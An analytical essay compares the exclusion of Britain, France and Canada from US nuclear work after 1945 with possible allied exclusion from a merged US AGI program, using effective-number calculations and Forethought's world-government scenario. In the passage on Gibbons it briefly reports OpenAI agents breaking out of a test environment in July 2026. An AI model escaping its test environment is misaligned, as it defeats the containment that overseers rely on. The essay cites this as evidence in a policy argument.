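Attlee might have given up the bomb if every other country had. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) shows from cabinet papers that Attlee's main aim in late 1946 was a satisfactory system of international control. The American proposal at the United Nations would have banned all nuclear weapons, including British ones. Attlee didn't intend to accept an American monopoly if the plan failed. The Soviet Union wouldn't allow the inspections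 the plan required, and it collapsed.

Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, warns that earlier research has often downplayed the problems between Britain and the United States. The warning is fair, because the Americans had already cut Britain off in early 1943, and ministers in 1945 could remember this when they made their early decisions, before the McMahon Act. Britain would very probably have built a bomb even without the Act, but the Act removed the main alternative, a joint program good enough to make a separate one seem wasteful.

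The effect of exclusion on timing and cost is clearer. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos and now led the British work, began by writing down everything the returning scientists could remember about the plutonium bomb. This got around much of Groves's secrecy but left gaps, especially in how to handle plutonium metal, and Britain still had to build its own reactors. Britain tested a bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, nearly six years after the formal decision to build one. With American plans and materials, it could presumably have done this sooner and for less than the £100 million that Attlee's government had hidden from Parliament.

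### How Britain got back in

Churchill, who had returned to office in 1951, hoped Britain's first atomic test would persuade the Americans to share nuclear research again. But within a month the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful, and one congressman compared exchanging nuclear information with Britain to "trading a horse for a rabbit".

Britain responded by building a hydrogen bomb too, and tested one successfully in November 1957. A month earlier, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, which showed that its rockets could threaten American cities. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In practice only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, twelve years after the McMahon Act.

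The 1958 rule rewarded Britain for building the weapons that American secrecy was meant to keep to the United States. It is probably the best historical argument for an allied AI program, even one that never reaches the frontier, since partial success might persuade the United States to share its research again. But Sputnik also gave the United States a reason to cooperate, so it is hard to say how much the British hydrogen bomb mattered.

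Holmes argues that the restored relationship was so unequal that it ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. After 1958 Britain based its warheads on American designs. It then planned to rely on the American Skybolt missile, but Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962, and Britain had to negotiate for the submarine-launched Polaris instead. "Ended" may be too strong, because Britain kept the right to fire Polaris on its own when supreme national interests were at stake. An ally would find it harder to get an equivalent right over an AI model that ran on American servers.

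### What France and Canada did

When France fell in 1940, French scientists brought most of the world's heavy water, which is used in one type of reactor, to England. Several of them later worked at the Montreal laboratory. Britain had secretly promised one of them, Hans von Halban, that it would share nuclear information with France after the war in exchange for the use of French patents. When the Americans found out in 1944, they objected that this broke the Quebec Agreement's rule on sharing information with third parties, and Britain gave way. Anderson wanted to offer France a later place in the project, but Churchill refused.

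Similar terms in an AI agreement could divide Europe. If Britain joined the US program and promised to tell nobody else about it, the British government might have to stop cooperating with Mistral or the joint European lab, EFAI.

French scientists, however, brought home what they had learned abroad. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had worked on plutonium in Chicago and Montreal, led the team that separated the first French plutonium in 1949. France had started its atomic energy commission in 1945, but the commission's early work was civilian, and its first scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, opposed making weapons. Serious preparation for a bomb began only in the mid-1950s. By then France had lost a war in Indochina and West Germany was about to rearm. The Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt, strengthened the case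 for a bomb. In April 1958 the government ordered preparations for a test in early 1960, and France carried it out in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

The wars and diplomatic defeats of the 1950s seem to have done more than American secrecy to make French leaders want independence. Secrecy may have contributed, and it certainly made the French weapons program slower and more expensive. But if it had been the main reason France decided to build a weapon, we might expect work to have started much earlier, because France was excluded more completely than Britain. The Anglo-American agreement of July 1958 can't explain the decision either, because France had ordered a test three months earlier.

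Canada started from a better position than France. Its scientists had worked with the British and French in Montreal, and in September 1945 they started the first reactor outside the United States, at Chalk River in Ontario. Howe told Parliament that December that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs. The government kept to that policy after the McMahon Act shut Canada out eight months later. It concentrated on civilian reactors and sold plutonium to the Americans. Some also went to the British program.

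Canada could safely abstain because the United States would almost certainly defend it regardless, if only to protect American territory. It also had no great-power tradition to maintain. The three allies responded differently to the same American law, largely because their own ambitions and fears differed. On this evidence, exclusion from an AGI program would be most likely to produce a rival in a country such as France, which already wants to be independent and doubts that Washington will protect it. A Canadian government might again settle for being a supplier, especially if Cohere can earn enough from it to stay in business.

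### What Klaus Fuchs did

The strongest evidence for excluding allies is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission whom Belfield also cites. Fuchs, a communist, became a British citizen in 1942. British security cleared him, Groves accepted the clearance, and he worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet program a year or two.

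Fuchs wasn't the only Soviet spy among the British. In 1946, a Soviet defector's evidence exposed Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked in Montreal. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who dealt with atomic matters in Washington, was also a Soviet agent. An American-only project would have kept its secrets from all three.

Moscow would have learned much of the plutonium bomb design even without Klaus Fuchs, though probably in less detail. Two Americans, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed secrets from Los Alamos, and Hall was a physicist who knew a good deal about the design. The McMahon Act came too late to stop Fuchs from handing over the design, but it did limit what he could learn from the Americans afterwards. Back in Britain, he worked on the British bomb and kept passing information to Moscow.

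Fuchs's exposure did more damage to Britain than his spying had. In 1949, after the Soviet test, the United States was considering a plan to bring British scientists back for a limited time, in the hope of getting new ideas and a continued supply of uranium from the Congo. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the end of talks on the plan to the spy scandals of 1950 and 1951, which began with Fuchs. Even before the scandals, 72% of Americans in a September 1949 poll opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. Britain tightened its vetting of officials, partly, Holmes thinks, to reassure Washington.

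For AI, this suggests that allied governments should start vetting lab staff before they negotiate. One British spy could lead the United States to shut out every British lab for years, though it would be unlikely to shut out its own labs over an American spy.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Ord (2022) calls the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. He also warns that newer technologies aren't weapons in a total war and may involve more companies than national programs.

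The most obvious difference is who owns the technology. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and ran the whole bomb project, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Gibbons (2026) develops this objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. An elected president controls nuclear weapons and can be checked by impeachment or by a military that refuses an illegal order. AI executives answer to investors and decide what to release without a mandate from voters. Nuclear states guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing models as widely as they can. She cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 as a sign that AI will be harder to control than warheads.

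A US national program would remove much of the difference Gibbons describes, though she is right about AI companies as they are now. Officials would run the program and would have little reason to sell their best models widely. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better guide to how such a program would treat allies than to how OpenAI or Google treats them today.

Private ownership would still weaken Britain's bargaining position. The government could offer Tube Alloys in negotiations because it owned the project, and most of the scientists it sent to Los Alamos came home afterwards. It has no such control over DeepMind or its staff. Signing away the commercial side of atomic energy was also a fairly small sacrifice for Churchill, who mostly wanted the weapon. An ally that did the same with AI would give up much of AI's value.

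Cost is another problem. If Britain spent its hidden £100 million over about five years, that was less than 0.2% of its national income a year. Leicht's allied AI project would cost $125 billion a year, or roughly 3% of Britain's current national income if Britain paid for it alone. Attlee's ministers built the bomb despite thinking they couldn't afford it, but a modern government paying alone would have to spend a share of national income more than ten times as large.

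The bomb Britain tested in 1952 could destroy a city, so it was worth having even though it came late and the Americans were about to build something much more powerful. A country doesn't need the best bombs to deter an attack. An AI model from six years ago, by contrast, would be nearly useless against a current one in a cyberattack or a research race. Unless AI progress levels off, even an exclusion much shorter than Britain's twelve years could leave allies permanently behind. The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies because, he argues in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), they tend to carry a reassuring ending, such as the idea that the world managed the nuclear arms race. Allies who take comfort from the 1958 agreement may be making the mistake of expecting such an ending.

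AI is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Inspectors can track nuclear material far more reliably than the components of an AI system. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. After Fuchs gave Moscow a design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. This makes the security case for excluding allies stronger than it was in 1946, although exclusion wouldn't stop an American spy like Hall.

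## Whether merging would reduce or increase the number of power centres

Merging the American labs would reduce the number of independent AI developers, whatever happened to the allies. The number of countries with their own frontier program could fall if Washington absorbed the allied labs, stay the same if it left them as they were, or rise if it drove allied governments to build a joint program.

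### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that a single Western project would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are not certain of this, and think nobody should be very confident that centralising is a good idea.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but the gain might be small, because regulation could slow that race without a merger and teams inside one project might still compete. A merger would also remove the reasons rival companies have to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

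The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the US lead, which would let the government slow down when AI is about to overtake people. But China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to order a pause.

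Merging could also either improve or weaken security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson expect that fewer thieves would be able to steal the model weights. They are less sure that China would be less likely to succeed, because it is among the most capable thieves and would try harder.

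They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with a rival, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. The president could also supervise one project more closely than five.

Excluded allies would suffer mainly from losing access. One remedy Hadshar and Davidson suggest is to let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Another is to require a leading lab to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. If Washington let Mistral and Cohere buy these weights too, the rule would limit how far they could fall behind. But the government could drop the rule once the project no longer needed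 anyone's goodwill.

### Counting developers and counting states

Hadshar and Davidson mostly use "Western" to mean American. They treat DeepMind as a US company because most of its data centres are in the United States, and they assume AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the US and China to matter. They think merging Western projects would have larger benefits if the projects were spread across several countries, because it is hard to regulate a race across borders. They think it would also do more harm in that case, because it would concentrate more power.

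A single "Western" project could therefore include or exclude the allies, and we need two counts to tell these cases apart. The developer count is the number of separate organisations that train frontier AI. The state count is the number of countries, or groups of countries, with a frontier program under their own control. Belfield is counting developers when he says his partnership would reduce the number of Western projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

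A Canadian bank choosing a supplier should care how many developers there are. In June 2026, it could have replaced Fable 5 with an OpenAI model. A Canadian government that fears American coercion should care more about how many countries the developers are based in. Having several American suppliers gives it much less protection, because they all have to obey the same export orders.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds frontier developers in only two countries, the United States and China. As of 30 July 2026, no company based elsewhere had trained a model that reached the paper's strict threshold, which comes from a California law.

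### A worked example

Counting every developer equally would give a small startup the same weight as OpenAI. Political scientists have a similar problem with small parties in parliaments, and Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed a solution in 1979. Their "effective number" is the number of equal-sized parties that would make a parliament equally fragmented, as Trinity College Dublin explains. To calculate it, square each party's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

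N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Four developers with 25% each give an effective number of 4. One developer with 97% and three with 1% each give 1.06, because the three small ones add almost nothing. If the shares are of chips, the sum of their squares is the chance that two chips picked at random belong to the same developer.

Suppose four American developers, one of them Google (including DeepMind), each have 18% of the world's frontier AI capacity. Two Chinese developers have 10% each, and two labs in different allied countries have 4% each. These shares are invented to show how the count works.

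By developer, the squared shares add up to 4 × 0.18² + 2 × 0.10² + 2 × 0.04² = 0.153, so the effective number is 6.5. By state, the United States has 72%, China 20% and each ally 4%. Those squared shares add up to 0.72² + 0.20² + 2 × 0.04² = 0.562, so the effective number is 1.8.

The table shows the same calculation for three possible outcomes of a US merger. In the last one, the allies pool their labs and also attract ten percentage points' worth of people and other resources from the United States.

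| Case | Shares by developer (%) | Effective number by developer | Shares by state (%) | Effective number by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 18, 18, 18, 18, 10, 10, 4, 4 | 1 ÷ 0.153 = 6.5 | 72, 20, 4, 4 | 1 ÷ 0.562 = 1.8 |
| US absorbs the allied labs | 80, 10, 10 | 1 ÷ 0.660 = 1.5 | 80, 20 | 1 ÷ 0.680 = 1.5 |
| US excludes them and they carry on as before | 72, 10, 10, 4, 4 | 1 ÷ 0.542 = 1.8 | 72, 20, 4, 4 | 1 ÷ 0.562 = 1.8 |
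| US excludes them and they pool | 62, 18, 10, 10 | 1 ÷ 0.437 = 2.3 | 62, 20, 18 | 1 ÷ 0.457 = 2.2 |

Even in the best case, the merger cuts the effective number of developers from 6.5 to 2.3. The effective number of states falls from 1.8 to 1.5 if the United States absorbs the allies, doesn't change if it leaves them alone, and rises to 2.2 if the allies pool and grow.

Merging alone wouldn't raise the state count, which would stay at 1.8 if the two allied labs kept their combined 8%. The count rises because ten percentage points move from the United States to the allies. Much of that shift would have to be in people, such as foreign researchers whom a citizens-only program had turned away.

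According to *The Effective Number of Parties* (2009), the formula tends to give unrealistically high scores when the largest share is above 50%, as the American share is in every state count above. A country with 80% of the capacity might face no serious rival, yet the effective number could still be about 1.5, halfway between one power and two. A harsher measure divides one by the largest share and ignores the other shares. That gives 1.4 before the merger, 1.25 after absorption, 1.4 after exclusion and 1.6 after pooling. These numbers are lower, but the cases stay in the same order.

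### How the real shares compare

Nobody has measured shares of frontier capacity as a whole, but there are estimates for chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The effective number of power centres, counted by state, is therefore 1.8 or 1.9, depending on how the other 18% is divided between countries.

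China's share is smaller if we count compute by owner instead of by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which another Epoch estimate puts at roughly a third of China's total.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates the compute of the five developers that have the most, all of them American. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic probably had at least a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google's and Meta's frontier labs each used perhaps half of their parent company's chips. On these figures, the five labs were equivalent to between four and five equal-sized developers, and a merger would replace them with one.

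The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A merged program would therefore start well below the 72% in the example unless the government also took chips from cloud companies and their other customers.

The number of developers might fall substantially even without a merger. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them, increase it a third faster each year than the world as a whole, and have about 80% within five years. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger does less additional harm if the market would have concentrated power anyway.

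### Minimum scale

The formula gives some weight to every lab, however small, but a lab needs a certain amount of compute to train a frontier model. If 4% of the world's capacity isn't enough, the two allied labs shouldn't be in the state count. Leaving them out gives the United States 78% of the remaining capacity and China 22%, for an effective number of 1.5 before any merger. Absorbing the allied labs would then barely change the state count, because the allies had no frontier program to lose, though they would lose the chance to build one later.

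It matters a great deal whether the minimum is fixed or depends on what the leader spends. Leicht estimates that an allied project needs about 3 million chips and 5–6 gigawatts of power, roughly what one major American lab has planned to add. Europe could probably find the power. Emmanuel Macron wrote on 1 December 2026 that France had reserved 25 gigawatts for data-centre projects, though it had only 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031. That is more than three times what Leicht thinks the project needs, but only about 5% of the forecast world total.

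China has frontier AI developers, which is some evidence that a country can have them without matching American spending. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this comparison exaggerates the gap because the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each would achieve little.

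The formula can even give the worse choice a higher score. If France and Canada each built a program with 9% instead of sharing one with 18%, the effective number of states would rise from 2.2 to 2.3, even though both programs might be too small to train a frontier model.

Scale also affects whether a program can pay for itself. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. An allied program with 18% of the revenue would break even only if total revenue were about 5.6 times the program's cost. Otherwise its governments would have to keep subsidising it.

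### A growing lead and a chip ban

The effective number describes a single moment, so it can't show whether a third program would last. Suppose the allies reach 18% and the American program's AI then speeds up its research. If American capacity grows a third faster each year than everyone else's, the US share rises from 62% to 79% in three years and the allied share falls to 10%. The effective number of states drops from 2.2 to 1.5, about the same as if the US had absorbed the allies at the start.

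This growth rate is also invented, but it fits Leicht's expectation that labs will pull further ahead if they keep their best AI agents to themselves.

A chip ban could shrink the allied share even faster. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the allies held 18% of the chips and couldn't buy more, while everyone else's stock tripled every year, their share would fall to 7% after one year and 2% after two, even though their old chips would still work.

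China has been under American chip restrictions for years, and it has Huawei, a large domestic maker of AI chips. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, the figure could be about 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Europe has no AI chipmaker on Huawei's scale. An alliance that included South Korea would have its own memory, but it would still need someone to design and manufacture the processors.

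### An ally with a veto

The table treats the 80% program as a single actor, which is right only if Washington makes all the program's decisions. Under the voting rules that Forethought proposes, a major decision would need support from six of the nine founding countries. The United States would have to be one of them because the others couldn't reach the required two-thirds of the votes without it.

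We can estimate how much power this gives each founder. One standard method imagines the founders agreeing to a proposal one at a time, in random order, and gives the credit to the country whose agreement makes it pass. The United States gets the credit whenever at least five allies have agreed before it, which is true in four of the nine places it could have in the order. It therefore has 44% of the voting power, and each of the eight allies has about 7%. (This assumes that companies buy all the shares on sale, so that American votes alone pass the two-thirds mark.)

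Putting those shares into the same formula gives 4.2 effective decision-makers on major questions and 1 on ordinary ones, which the United States could settle alone. Belfield's partnership would probably score 1 on both, because he expects the US government to decide after consulting its partners. A program with a score of 1.5 in the table could therefore be one that Britain, Japan, Germany and Canada can stop together, or one that they can object to but not stop.

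### When the first program could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the number of power centres could fall to one. If people can control AGI, whoever builds it first has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board would control a superintelligence. The board might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. It would in effect govern the world unless it chose to give some of that power back.

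Forethought admits that this is speculative. It depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outside help. Allied suppliers would have time to bargain if the project needed new Dutch machines and Korean memory to keep improving its AI, but they might have no time if better software were enough.

A private company is the AGI developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. A US national AGI program would remove that check. Other countries would then have to restore the balance of power themselves, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got a copy of the model weights.

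Bringing the allies into the program would make this harder. Forethought notes that a group of governments would have more military power than the United States alone, could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential opponents outside. It still prefers such a group to a single government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Merging would therefore replace checks from outside the program with checks inside it. This could be a good exchange if the allies have a real veto, but if they are only consulted, the rest of the world would be worse off than with an American-only program that Europe and East Asia could still pressure.

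Forethought also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This argument gives little reason to include allies, because an American-only program would already answer to about 340 million people and adding the eight allied founders would only roughly double that. The case for including them therefore has to rest on their ability to stop an American government from becoming a dictatorship.

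Forethought recommends offering countries left out of the project large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. Without these, a country that expected to come under a world government might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack. An American-only program would have to make those promises to Britain and France as well as to China.

### When exclusion would create a lasting third power centre

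Britain could stop once it had a working nuclear bomb, but an allied AI program would have to keep up with the United States indefinitely. It would also have to stop depending on American cloud servers and coding agents.

The allies would have to put most of what they had into one program. Canada and Europe show signs of moving this way. In autumn 2026 Canada joined the EU's joint supercomputing body, which will let Canadian labs apply to use the Jupiter supercomputer, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The Canadian government also announced it was taking a stake in Cohere. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that Canadian users will also have access to the seven planned European gigafactories. It quotes Leicht as saying that sharing compute is one of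 the most obvious things middle powers can do soon, but that Canada and Europe still depend on the United States.

Other possible members are moving closer to Washington. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the November supply-chain declaration, which A News describes as part of an American-led initiative called Pax Silica. They could still join an allied program, but the declaration gives Washington an existing group in which to offer them something better than that program.

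They would also have to get the chips before Washington decided to stop them, and keep getting more afterwards. Leicht proposes threatening Nvidia's own supplies so that Nvidia lobbies the US government to let the sales continue. This might work while Nvidia is selling to many customers. But a national program that bought most of Nvidia's output could make up for the lost sales, and Nvidia would then have less reason to lobby for European buyers.

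Leicht budgets $65 billion for staff, who would include about 3,000 engineers. At least $10 billion of that would replace the shares they would give up by leaving American labs. He expects their knowledge to become harder to obtain as the labs split it between teams. If the labs merged into one program, its staff would probably be even harder to recruit.

Governments would then have to keep paying after their first success. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, and that the model would need a successor about three months later. He suggests pushing companies in member countries to buy the allied model even when an American one is available. That would bring in revenue, but those companies could end up paying for a worse model.

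Finally, the American lead would have to grow slowly enough for the allies to catch up. But if progress is slow, being a few months behind is less dangerous, and allied governments would have less reason to spend $500 billion. If progress is fast enough to alarm them into spending it, they may not have two years to build the first model.
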